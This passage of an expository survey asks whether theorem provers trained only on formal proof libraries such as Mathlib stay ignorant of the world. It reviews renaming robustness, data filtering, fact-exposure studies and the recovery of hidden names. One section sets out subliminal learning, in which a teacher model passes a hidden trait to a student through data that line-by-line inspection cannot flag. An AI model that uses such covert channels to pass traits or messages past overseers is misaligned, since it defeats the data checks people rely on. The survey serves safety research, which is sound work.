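A model may also do worse after renaming mainly because the wording no longer matches what it has seen before, rather than because the names' meaning is gone.

Olejniczak and colleagues tested this more broadly. They argue that a prover should be equally likely to prove two statements if simple steps in Lean turn each into the other. To measure how far provers fall short of this, they wrote 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each problem in miniF2F, a standard set of 488 formal problems at the level of school competitions. One version has (*x* + 2)² where the original has *x*² + 4*x* + 4. They used Lean to check that each version and its original imply each other.

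A language model renamed the variables and hypotheses in only about a fifth of the variants, in addition to the other changes. Names from Mathlib, such as `Finset` for finite sets, had to stay because the statements depend on the library. The main scores pool all the variants, so they can't separate the effect of new variable names from that of rearranged formulas.

These are the scores of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 when it had eight attempts at each problem. It can write a proof directly or first reason about the problem in ordinary language.

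| Mode and half of the benchmark | Original wording | Random variant | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, validation half | 78.4% | 71.1% | 7.3 |
| Direct, test half | 61.7% | 59.7% | 2.0 |
| With reasoning, validation half | 78.1% | 75.9% | 2.2 |
| With reasoning, test half | 71.0% | 68.5% | 2.5 |

The largest loss is on the validation half, which developers commonly use to choose between model versions. The researchers take this as a sign that the prover depends on forms of problems used in that process. A prover that relied on the meaning of names should have had similar losses on both halves.

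They also conclude that reasoning makes provers more robust. For this prover, the loss is smaller with reasoning on the validation half but slightly larger on the test half. Two other reasoning provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, also did worse on the variants, by about three to four points with a single attempt.

Rewording a statement sometimes helped. In a few cases, direct proving failed in all 64 attempts at the original statement but succeeded in all 16 at another version. Dividing DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 64 direct attempts among eight variants raised its score on the test half from 66.8% to 68.8%. So renaming experiments probably measure, at least in part, a prover's sensitivity to any change in the text.

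The same figures give a rough idea of how much reasoning in ordinary language helps a general model write proofs. With eight attempts each, reasoning in words raised the score on the test half from 61.7% to 71.0%. But each reasoning attempt produces nine to ten times as much text as a direct one. With 64 direct attempts, which produce about as much text as eight reasoning attempts, the direct score on the test half rises to 66.8%, still below 71.0%. On the validation half, the same comparison puts direct proving slightly ahead, at 79.5% against 78.1%. For these problems, reasoning in prose seems useful but not essential, at least for a model already trained on a great deal of prose.

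### Training without ordinary text

Anyone who wants an ignorant prover most needs to know what it loses by never seeing ordinary text. Polu and Sutskever gave an early answer in 2020 with GPT-f, a language model that wrote Metamath proofs. They trained some versions from random weights on formal proofs alone, and pretrained others on general web pages, computer code, or a collection of mathematical text and code.

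A model with about 700 million parameters proved a little over 30% of test theorems without pretraining and a little over 40% after pretraining on the mathematical collection. Pretraining on general web pages helped less, which suggests that the model benefited more from additional mathematics than from knowledge of the world. But the mathematical collection also contained plenty of English, so the comparison can't show how a prover would do with much more mathematics and no ordinary language.

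Later developers mostly accepted the benefit and built their provers on general models. No one seems to have run a similar comparison on a current prover, so it is unclear whether the gap would be larger or smaller today.

One way to replace human text is to generate formal data. Trinh and colleagues did this for AlphaGeometry (2024), which proves theorems in plane geometry. Their program drew random figures and used geometric rules to derive conclusions from them. It then traced each conclusion back to the parts of the figure that its proof needed. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, and the researchers trained a language model on these alone, starting from random weights.

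AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its rule-based part solved 14 without the language model, which suggested extra points and lines when the rules could not finish a proof. People had written the rules and translated the problems into the system's language, which covered only certain kinds of plane geometry. This is a strong result for a model trained without ordinary text, in a domain where a program can produce unlimited examples and do much of the proving itself.

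For its successor, AlphaGeometry2 (2025), Chervonyi and colleagues trained two models on generated geometry, one from random weights and one that had first learned from mathematical text. The second started with a lower prediction error, but after enough training the two were about equal. Pretraining may have helped GPT-f so much because it had only tens of thousands of human-written proofs to learn from. If that is right, a formal-only prover needs more formal data more than it needs English. It is unclear whether anyone can generate data of this quality for all of Mathlib's subjects.

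Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, removed even the human-written problems from training. Their system works in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". It starts with three axioms and one rule, which says that from *X* and *X* → *Y* you may conclude *Y*. Two of the axioms are

1. *X* → (*Y* → *X*)
2. (*X* → (*Y* → *Z*)) → ((*X* → *Y*) → (*X* → *Z*))

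and the third concerns negation. Even the theorem that *A* implies *A* takes five steps:

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* → ((*A* → *A*) → *A*) | Axiom 1 |
| 2 | (*A* → ((*A* → *A*) → *A*)) → ((*A* → (*A* → *A*)) → (*A* → *A*)) | Axiom 2 |
| 3 | (*A* → (*A* → *A*)) → (*A* → *A*) | The rule, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | *A* → (*A* → *A*) | Axiom 1 |
| 5 | *A* → *A* | The rule, from 4 and 3 |

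The system begins with random steps. When it proves a formula other than its target, it adds that formula to its list of goals and learns from the steps that led there. After a round of training, it picks out general theorems that are hard for it to prove again, and it can use each as a single step in the next round. After six rounds it had discovered tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38 for reuse.

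Ota and colleagues used 30 problems from a 1952 logic textbook as the test. The system had found proofs of 30% of them. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved about 23% under the same rules. These figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem and the new system had made over a million search attempts in all. GPT-5 did better when its prompt included the 38 theorems, which the new system had found without ever seeing human mathematics, even though GPT-5 had been trained on a great deal of it.

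The choice of axioms and the design of the search were almost the only human contributions to this system. Its theorems have labels like `Thm1`, and its input consists of variables, arrows, a symbol for falsity and separators. But propositional logic is a very small part of mathematics. A truth table can determine whether any of its formulas is valid, so the only difficulty is finding a proof from these particular axioms. Ota and colleagues leave richer systems, such as first-order logic and set theory, to future work. A prover would need such a system even to state Euclid's theorem.

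## What a model could learn about the world from such text

A formal-only model would probably learn Mathlib's licence, the names of its busiest authors and a fair amount of English, but not many other facts about the world. No published study seems to have tested this directly. Researchers have scored formal-only models such as Roosterize and Graph2Tac on naming lemmas and proving theorems, but not on other knowledge. The estimate above therefore rests on experiments with computer code, invented biographies and filtered web text, none of which closely resembles a proof library.

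### Models trained only on code

Ordinary program code is the closest thing to a proof library that anyone has tested. Like a proof library, it has strict syntax, names made of English words, comments and licence headers. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six 470-million-parameter language models from random weights on 200 billion tokens each. They varied the share of code in the training data, filled the rest with ordinary text, and tested the models on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

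| Share of code in training | World knowledge, compared with the model trained on text alone |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% lower |
| 75% | 31% lower |
| 100% | 86% lower |

These losses are relative, so if the text-only model had answered 10% of the questions correctly, the code-only model would have answered 1.4% correctly. Aryabumi and colleagues attribute the drop to the code containing nothing from which a model could learn the answers. The code-only model's remaining correct answers may come from comments and quoted text, or from lucky guesses.

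The code-only model may also have failed some questions because it couldn't follow the English. Its score on tests of reasoning in ordinary language was only 18.3% below the text-only model's, but this is weak evidence that it had learned the language well. Many of these tests offer a few possible answers, so a model can score fairly well by guessing, which it can't do on the factual questions. The two drops in score therefore don't show how much of the problem was missing facts and how much was poor English.

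A model trained only on Mathlib would probably do even worse on these questions. Public code deals with shops, games, maps and bank accounts, and there is far more of it. If a line of Mathlib averages 15 tokens, the library has about 30 million tokens, so each of the six models was trained on over 6,000 times as much. However, those models had 470 million parameters, which is small by current standards. World knowledge nearly tripled when Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on mixtures of code and text, but they did not report a code-only model of that size.

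The trivia questions are also a poor test of the knowledge that matters most for safety, because they are mostly about people, places and events. A code-only model could have learned a great deal about operating systems and networks without improving its trivia score, and the same would apply to a prover trained on the seL4 proofs.

A model can learn a language from scraps of text more easily than it can learn facts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Since about a fifth of Mathlib's non-blank lines are comments, a model trained on the source files would very likely learn to write plausible mathematical English. Every comment gives it practice in the same grammar, but it can learn a particular fact about the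 world only where the text states it.

### How often a fact has to appear

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how often a model must see a fact during training to learn it. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, a birth city, an employer and three other attributes, and trained models from random weights on their biographies. Because the people were fictional and most of their attributes were random, the models couldn't have guessed those attributes or learned them elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li counted a combination such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996) as one piece of knowledge, and each time the model saw it during training as one exposure.

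The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. They could use this knowledge to answer questions, not only recite the text.

Mathlib contains so little world knowledge that storage would not be a limit. Suppose each of its roughly 7,200 files has two authors out of a possible 500, and one of ten years in its copyright line. Each author takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits and each year takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3, so the headers contain about

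7,200 × (2 × 9 + 3.3) ≈ 150,000 bits.

A model with 100 million parameters could store several hundred times as much, even at 1 bit per parameter. Whether it learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the text.

The licence sentence appears in nearly every file, so one pass through the library gives the model thousands of exposures to it. Someone who wrote 200 files is named in 200 headers, so five passes give 1,000 exposures to that name. A formal-only model would therefore learn the licence sentence and the names of frequent contributors well.

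If a single docstring cites a textbook by Gouvêa and no other file mentions the book, ten passes would give the model ten exposures, all in the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li give no figure for a fact that rare. The model might learn to complete the sentence without being able to use the information anywhere else. But developers with a small library can train on it many more times. A hundred passes through 30 million tokens come to 3 billion, only 1.5% of what each of the code models was trained on. How well a formal-only model learns rare facts could depend as much on the number of passes as on the library's content.

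Words that appear thousands of times need more careful interpretation, because frequent exposure to a word doesn't guarantee exposure to a particular fact about it. A model could see `fourier` thousands of times without ever seeing that Joseph Fourier was French.

Surrounding text also affects how many facts a model can store. When only one token in eight belonged to the biographies and the rest was useless text, the models' capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Most of Mathlib isn't about people or institutions, so a model might likewise store fewer of its rare facts about them. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 by putting a special token in front of every useful passage, because the model then learned which passages were worth remembering. Lean's comments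 always begin with the same few symbols, which might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What happens when a topic is missing

The experiments so far concern facts that a corpus contains. Other researchers have removed a topic from ordinary training text to see whether the resulting model lacks information about it. It largely does, until someone supplies the information another way.

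O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to list the key terms in a collection of papers on that biology. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. They trained some models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and others of the same size on the original data.

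The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the missing biology, they scored at chance level when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models (training them further after they were finished) on the removed kind of text. The models resisted this for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, while earlier safeguards that others had added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps.

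Putting the information in the prompt was much easier. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models could use it well. A formal-only prover would presumably have the same weakness, because if its task includes the definitions of an auction or a processor, it doesn't need to have learned them in training.

O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false biology to the training data, reasoning that wrong beliefs would be even harder to correct than missing ones. The false documents often raised the models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models find shortcuts in the questions. This is a reason to be careful about replacing real names in a proof library with misleading ones.

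Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from training data instead of entire documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. A small classifier marked medical words and phrases, and the training program either ignored them when it adjusted the model or replaced them with a blank marker. With blanks, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Their performance declined slightly in biology but not noticeably in most other subjects.

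Fine-tuning on enough medical text brought the filtered models up to the level of an unfiltered one. This recovery took 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure.

Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate medical tokens from others. It worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, but had more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. Their explanation is that the filtered models had learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text, which requires no medical knowledge.

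These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an ignorant model, but for several reasons they may not carry over to a proof library.

World knowledge in Mathlib is spread through almost every line, because the names contain English words. A topic such as medicine, by contrast, appears only in certain documents and phrases, and a model can learn English well without them. Replacing Mathlib's names with blanks would make the statements useless. Renaming them consistently would keep the statements usable, but neither study tested this.

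Discarding material from a small library is also harder. O'Brien and colleagues discarded millions of documents and made up the difference by training on slightly more of what was left, but discarding 8% of Mathlib would remove theorems that later files depend on. A model is also likely to make many passes over a small library, so it would repeatedly see any fact the filter missed.

A proof library is easier to filter than web text in one respect, because a Lean parser can identify exactly where a comment begins and ends. The web filters had to classify passages by topic, and even Rathi and Radford's best classifier made mistakes.

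Restoring the knowledge might also be harder than it was in these studies. The filtered models already knew English and lacked one subject, whereas a model trained on Lean without comments or readable names would have to learn English first. That should slow down anyone fine-tuning it on ordinary text, but no one has measured by how much.

### When a general model writes the proofs

Filtering relies on the unwanted information being somewhere in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an exception called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait writes text unrelated to it, and a student model trained on that text acquires the trait.

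Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment.

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
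5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student then names cats much more often. This matters for proof libraries because general models have already written more Lean than Mathlib's human authors have, and the developers of a formal-only prover may want to use that Lean.

Most of the evidence for the effect comes from students and teachers that started as the same model. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start with, and let θ₀ + δ be the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait, where δ is small. For any input *x*, the teacher's output is approximately

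f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Jδ,

where *J* is the matrix that describes how the output changes with each weight. The student starts at θ₀ and tries to reduce half the squared distance between its output and the teacher's. One training step of size η changes its weights by

ηJᵀJδ.

The inner product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but not away from it, even if *x* has nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts with different weights, the difference between the two outputs is no longer *J*δ, so the argument fails.

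That suggested a shared starting point might be essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it makes a large difference but isn't essential. They used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers trained several versions from different starting weights and with the data in a different order. The table compares students of a biased teacher with control students, which trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The middle column gives the share of the biased teacher's students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student.

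| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

There were exceptions, including one student with neither in common that gained 61 points. The strongest results between different models often came after training so long that the student's general command of language had suffered. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes another experiment, in which two students were trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector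 Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap. The trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activity, and the part of this direction that affects unrelated text is mostly specific to one model.

These results suggest that a formal-only prover would acquire little in this way, because it shares no starting point with the general model that wrote its data. Tang and colleagues also found that models learn little as students when they are very early in training. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, one taken from step 2,000 of 143,000 acquired almost nothing, even from teachers that could influence students taken from later in training. By step 4,000, students could acquire the preference. A formal-only prover might also become more receptive as it trains, but the Pythia models had been trained on ordinary text during those steps, and it is unknown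 whether Lean would have the same effect.

A student also needs some way to express what it acquires. No experiment could detect a preference for cats in a model that has never encountered the word "cat". *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that some skills can also pass between models. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, had it answer unrelated questions and removed everything about letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, and to 59.8% when the researchers restricted which weights could change in both models.

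Teaching a skill the student lacked completely was harder. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. Its student picked up part of this ability from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but from text alone, which is all a proof library contains, it learned only the format of the answers. In Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting experiment, a student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

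It is also unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the student's instructions differed from those it had seen in training. But Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small Pythia model when training all its weights, so full training at most makes it less likely. The effect could therefore still occur in a prover trained from scratch, where developers adjust all the weights.

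Inspecting the content cannot rule this channel out. Tang and colleagues replaced each of the teacher's numbers with a random one, keeping only how often the biased teacher began a list with each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in another family of models. A reader who checked every line would find nothing suspicious. Proofs could carry similar habits, because there are usually many ways to prove a lemma, and a model has to choose a tactic, a variable name and an order for the steps. The kernel accepts any valid choice, so it would not filter these habits out.

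For libraries written by AI, the comments are probably a bigger risk than these habits. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, earlier studies found that influence passes between different models more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Comments also contain facts stated outright. Theorems generated by a hand-written program, like those AlphaGeometry trained on, don't have this problem because no teacher model is involved.

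### A test for a formal-only prover

A moderately sized experiment could replace most of this guesswork by training the same model separately on four versions of one library, with or without comments and with original or replaced names.

1. **Choose the library.** Combine Mathlib with some formalized physics, auctions and processor models, so that the data include all four classes of world knowledge.
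2. **Make the four versions.** Use consistent renaming for the names. Where comments remain, replace any Lean names quoted in them but leave the rest of the prose alone.
3. **Plant invented facts.** Add a fictional mathematician who lived in Lisbon, for example, and mention this once in a docstring. Plant other facts 10, 100 and 1,000 times, and put some of them in names instead, such as `lisbon_lemma`. No other part of the library can give these facts away, so they show how many exposures a model needs.
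4. **Train from random weights.** Let the models read single characters, because a ready-made vocabulary would contain English words. Give each model the same number of passes through the proofs, and train each version several times to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. **Ask by completion.** Give the model the beginning of a sentence and compare its probabilities for one true ending and three false ones. The false endings should be equally common in the library and about equally long. In the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46%, where blind guessing would give 25%.
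6. **Teach the format.** A model that trained without comments has never seen an English sentence and might fail only for that reason. Fine-tune every model on questions about some of the facts, then test it on the others.

The last step needs a control, because fine-tuning could itself teach the model something about the world. An untrained model should go through the same fine-tuning, and whatever it can answer afterwards did not come from the library. Testing a general model that has trained on the same proofs would show whether the questions can be answered at all.

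Linear probes would be a useful addition, but they are easy to misread. If a probe can tell auctions from algebra inside a model trained without comments or readable names, that shows only that the model represents the two kinds of definitions differently. Rathi and Radford's medical models could do something similar without medical knowledge. The experimenters should also run each probe on a network with random weights, since a probe can sometimes succeed using only patterns in the input.

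The comparison between the four versions would then separate the effect of names from that of comments. Suppose the models chose the right ending this often (the figures are invented):

| | Comments kept | Comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 45% | 31% |
| Replaced names | 42% | 25% |

After training on the full library, the model scores 45%, which is 20 points above blind guessing. Deleting the comments lowers the score to 31%, while replacing the names lowers it only to 42%. Once the comments are gone, replacing the names removes 6 points rather than 3, because some facts appear in both places. With results like these, developers could delete the comments and keep readable names, and the model would retain only 6 points' worth of facts. If replacing the names had the larger effect, they would have to start with the names.

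## What can be recovered after the names are gone

Recovering the original names in a renamed proof library depends mostly on what the reader already knows. Someone who knows mathematics can restore many of them, often by comparing the library with a public one. A formal-only model has nothing to compare it with. It can learn how the renamed objects relate to one another, but not which of them correspond to things in the world.

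### Recognising arithmetic

Here is a small theory after consistent renaming, without comments:

```lean
inductive t1 where
  | t2 : t1
  | t3 : t1 → t1

def t4 : t1 → t1 → t1
  | x, .t2   => x
  | x, .t3 y => .t3 (t4 x y)

def t5 : t1 → t1 → t1
  | _, .t2   => .t2
  | x, .t3 y => t4 (t5 x y) x

def t6 (x : t1) : Prop :=
  x ≠ .t3 .t2 ∧ ∀ y z, t5 y z = x → y = .t3 .t2 ∨ z = .t3 .t2

theorem t7 (x : t1) : ∃ y z, t6 y ∧ t4 x z = y := …
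```

A reader who remembers some school mathematics could decipher it as follows.

1. `t1` has a first element, `t2`, and an operation, `t3`, that makes a new element from any existing one. The elements form an endless chain, like the natural numbers, with `t2` as 0 and `t3` as "add one".
2. `t4` leaves *x* unchanged if the second input is 0, and raising the second input by one raises the result by one. This is addition.
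3. `t5` gives 0 if the second input is 0, and raising the second input by one adds another *x*. This is multiplication.
4. `t3 t2` is 1, so `t6` describes a number other than 1 that is a product of two numbers only if one of them is 1. This is a prime.
5. `t7` states that for every number there is a prime at least as large, which is Euclid's theorem.

The reader has now recovered Euclid's name, along with anything else they know about him. The models in Li's scrambled Natural Number Game had a similar chance to recover the missing names and use what they knew about them.

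### Matching libraries by their theorems

A program can do something similar for a whole library. Gauthier and Kaliszyk (2014), in *Matching concepts across HOL libraries*, looked for the same concepts in the proof assistants HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL. Their program compares theorems rather than definitions, because definitions of the same concept can differ between systems. For example, Isabelle builds the integers from pairs of natural numbers, while HOL Light treats them as a subset of the real numbers, but people prove much the same theorems about integers in both.

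1. It replaces the constants in each theorem with placeholders and keeps logical signs such as ∀ and =. The theorem *x* × *y* = *y* × *x* becomes the pattern *a*(*x*, *y*) = *a*(*y*, *x*).
2. It lists the patterns in which each constant occurs.
3. It scores every pair of constants from the two libraries by the patterns they share.
4. It gives the best pair a common new name in both libraries and starts again. Theorems that mention this pair now have more specific patterns, which helps to identify the next one.

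The score for a pair is

S = (Σᵢ 1/(mᵢnᵢ)) / log(2 + MN).

Here mᵢ and nᵢ are the numbers of constants in each library that have the shared pattern *i*, and *M* and *N* are the total numbers of patterns for the two constants being compared. Rare patterns count far more than common ones. HOL Light has 25 commutative constants and HOL4 has 40, so sharing this property adds only 1/(25 × 40) = 0.001 to the sum, while sharing a pattern that fits one constant in each library adds 1.

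| Libraries | Correct matches before the first error | Correct among all those checked |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light and HOL4 | 112 | 177 of 203 |
| HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL | 65 | 109 of 131 |
| HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL | 55 | 78 of 98 |

The program ignored the names of the constants it was matching, so it would have done equally well if someone had renamed all of HOL4. But Gauthier and Kaliszyk had first matched the logical symbols by hand. In Lean, even "and" and "there exists" are named definitions, so a reader of a fully renamed library would have to identify these first. The researchers also couldn't say how many matches the program had missed, because finding out would require expert knowledge of both libraries.

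Some theorems suggest wrong matches. Gauthier and Kaliszyk (2017), in *Aligning Concepts across Proof Assistant Libraries*, point out that *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* × 1 = *x* have the same pattern, which suggests matching addition with multiplication and 0 with 1. Other theorems can resolve this. Multiplication distributes over addition but not the other way around, so a library won't contain the distributivity theorem with the two swapped. The newer program uses such connections by letting the scores of related pairs affect one another.

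The program also compares proof assistants with quite different logics. It proposed 188 matches between Rocq and HOL4, with fewer than ten errors in the first hundred. Results for Mizar were much weaker, with almost no exact matches after the fiftieth. The names led the researchers to think at first that one correct match, between Rocq's `rev_append` and HOL4's `REV`, was a mistake. They then read the definitions and found that both functions reverse a list and attach it to another.

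A concept in one library may also have no single counterpart in the other. *Sharing HOL4 and HOL Light proof knowledge* (2015) reports that an earlier version failed to match the complex numbers, because HOL Light has a special type for them and HOL4 uses pairs of real numbers. The 2017 program found this match by treating frequent combinations of constants as single concepts.

Undoing the renaming of Mathlib would be much easier than any of this, because the original is public and contains the same theorems in the same form. Aspinall and Kaliszyk mention an earlier proposal to name statements by recursive hashes. A hash is a short code computed from content, and a recursive hash of a statement incorporates the hashes of whatever the statement refers to. Hashes computed from structure alone would be the same for the renamed library and the original, so a reader could use them to look up most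 names directly. To distinguish definitions with identical structure, like PhysLean's electric and magnetic fields, the reader would also have to compare the theorems about them. Once the reader found the right file, they would also have its comments and its authors' names.

### Restoring names in programs

For code that isn't public, a reader has to rely on general experience. The closest evidence comes from tools that restore variable names in ordinary programs. Websites often send JavaScript in a minified form, with single letters in place of many names to save space. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab gives this example from its tool JSNice:

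```js
// minified
function f(a, b, c) { b.open('GET', a, false); b.send(c); }

// with predicted names
function f(fileUrl, req, message) {
  req.open('GET', fileUrl, false);
  req.send(message);
}
```

JSNice gets 63.4% of names exactly right. Leaving the minified code alone would get 25.3% right, because minification doesn't change every name. If JSNice kept all of those names, it restored about half of the rest.

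Names are harder to recover from compiled programs. Compiling and stripping a C program removes its variable names. A decompiler, which reconstructs readable code from the machine code, therefore has to use placeholders such as `v29`. *DIRE* (2019) describes a neural network that suggests better names. It uses the decompiled text and its syntax tree, and does better than methods that use the text alone, so the structure of a program evidently contains some information about its names.

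More recent tools use language models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*, trained models on decompiled code and, for each function, also gave them the names predicted for the functions it calls and those that call it. In their main example, from a program that sends data over a network, the model replaces the decompiler's `n` with the original name, `ip_hdrlen`, the length of a packet's header. This name never occurred in the training data, but the model could assemble it from familiar pieces. For names absent from training, precision (how much of what the tool suggested was right) reached 22.8%, compared with 17.3% and 8.5% for two earlier tools. In a separate comparison, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did 11.3 percentage points worse than the specially trained model, but those were early versions, and current general models would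 probably do much better.

All these tools had clues that a renamed proof corpus would lack. The JavaScript example still contains `open`, `GET` and `send`, which together suggest a request to a web server. The decompiled network program still calls standard functions by name. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes older tools that use such calls, along with structural patterns, to name variables. For example, the variables passed to `strcpy`, a function that copies text, are named as its source and destination. Consistent renaming would replace these names too, so accuracy on a renamed proof corpus would probably be lower. However, requiring an exact match is a strict test, because a reader who called the first variable `url` instead of `fileUrl` would have understood the program just as well.

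### Structure without a subject

A formal-only model trained on the renamed arithmetic could learn to use every definition, learn that `t4` gives the same result whichever order its arguments are in, and prove new theorems about `t6`. For pure mathematics, this may be all there is to know. Structuralists in the philosophy of mathematics hold that the number 1 is just the place after 0 in the structure of the natural numbers. On this view, the only thing the model lacks about `t3 t2` is its usual name, "one".

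Knowledge of the world is different, because many things in the world can have the same structure. Suppose a theory describes three objects and a relation, `t8`, that orders them. It fits Ann, Ben and Cal ordered by age, and also Everest, Mont Blanc and Snowdon ordered by height. Everything the theory states about the people is also true of the corresponding mountains, so adding more theorems wouldn't help a reader choose between them. The kernel's acceptance of the proofs doesn't help either, because it would accept them under any consistent renaming.

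The mathematician Max Newman used this kind of reasoning against Bertrand Russell in 1928. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and not what the parts or relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that structure alone provides almost no information.

Five coins can be given exactly the structure of a five-person family tree. Each coin is matched with a different person, and a relation *R* is defined to hold between two coins whenever the first coin's person is a parent of the second's. So someone who learns only that some relation with this structure holds among certain things learns only that there are at least five of them. Russell conceded this in a letter to Newman.

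A person needs to know more about relations than their structure to say which ones are real. Structure alone therefore can't justify rejecting *R* on the grounds that it is artificial and that physics is about real relations such as forces. A formal-only model would have even less information than Russell had assumed, because most theorems in a physics library don't claim that anything in the world satisfies their premises.

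Hilary Putnam applied a related argument to language. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he showed how to reinterpret the words in "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing which sentences are true. One might reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this adds another sentence to the theory, whose words, including "cause", could be reinterpreted in the same way. His critics objected that reference depends on people's actual contact with cats, however they describe it. David Lewis added that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones where possible.

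The critics' first reply is little help for a formal-only model, which has never had contact with a cat or an auction. Somebody who knew about auctions did write the definition that is now called `t9`, so a philosopher might say that `t9` still refers to prices. But the model couldn't recognise a price, and that ability is what matters for safety.

Both arguments show that structure does not logically determine what a theory is about, but they do not rule out a good guess. A substitution cipher keeps all the patterns of an English text, and although many readings are possible in principle, a codebreaker who knows English can soon read it. A formal-only model has no such background knowledge of the world. It could at most guess that some definitions have a source outside mathematics, because a group like SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1) recurs for no mathematical reason.

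### How a few labels could fix the rest

A general model can sometimes infer a fact that does not appear in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five cities, including Paris, with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on approximate distances between these and known cities, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city so that the task would not be too easy.

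One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third determines which of them is right, so the model has to combine several examples. When asked which city a label stood for, the trained models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. When asked what people eat there, they gave the correct food a probability of 57%, although the wrong answers were foods from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when it saw up to 200 of the examples in a prompt instead, which suggests that the trained models had made the inference during training.

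The models had already learned English, where Sydney is and what people eat in France. Suppose instead that every city had a number for a name, and a model had only the distances between cities. It could work out their relative positions, like dots on a blank globe. A reader with an atlas could turn the globe, or its mirror image, until the dots matched, but the model couldn't do this without an atlas. If somebody labelled three of the dots, a reader who knew where those three cities are could identify all the others, provided the three didn't lie on one great circle.

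If a prompt reveals that `t9` in a proof library means "price" and `t10` means "bidder", a general model could probably work out the rest and recognise an auction, because the definitions connect these terms to the bids, the goods and the rule for choosing a winner. A model trained without comments or readable names would not understand English, so "price" would be just another label to it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested did understand English, which is why they could use a passage of biology in a prompt.

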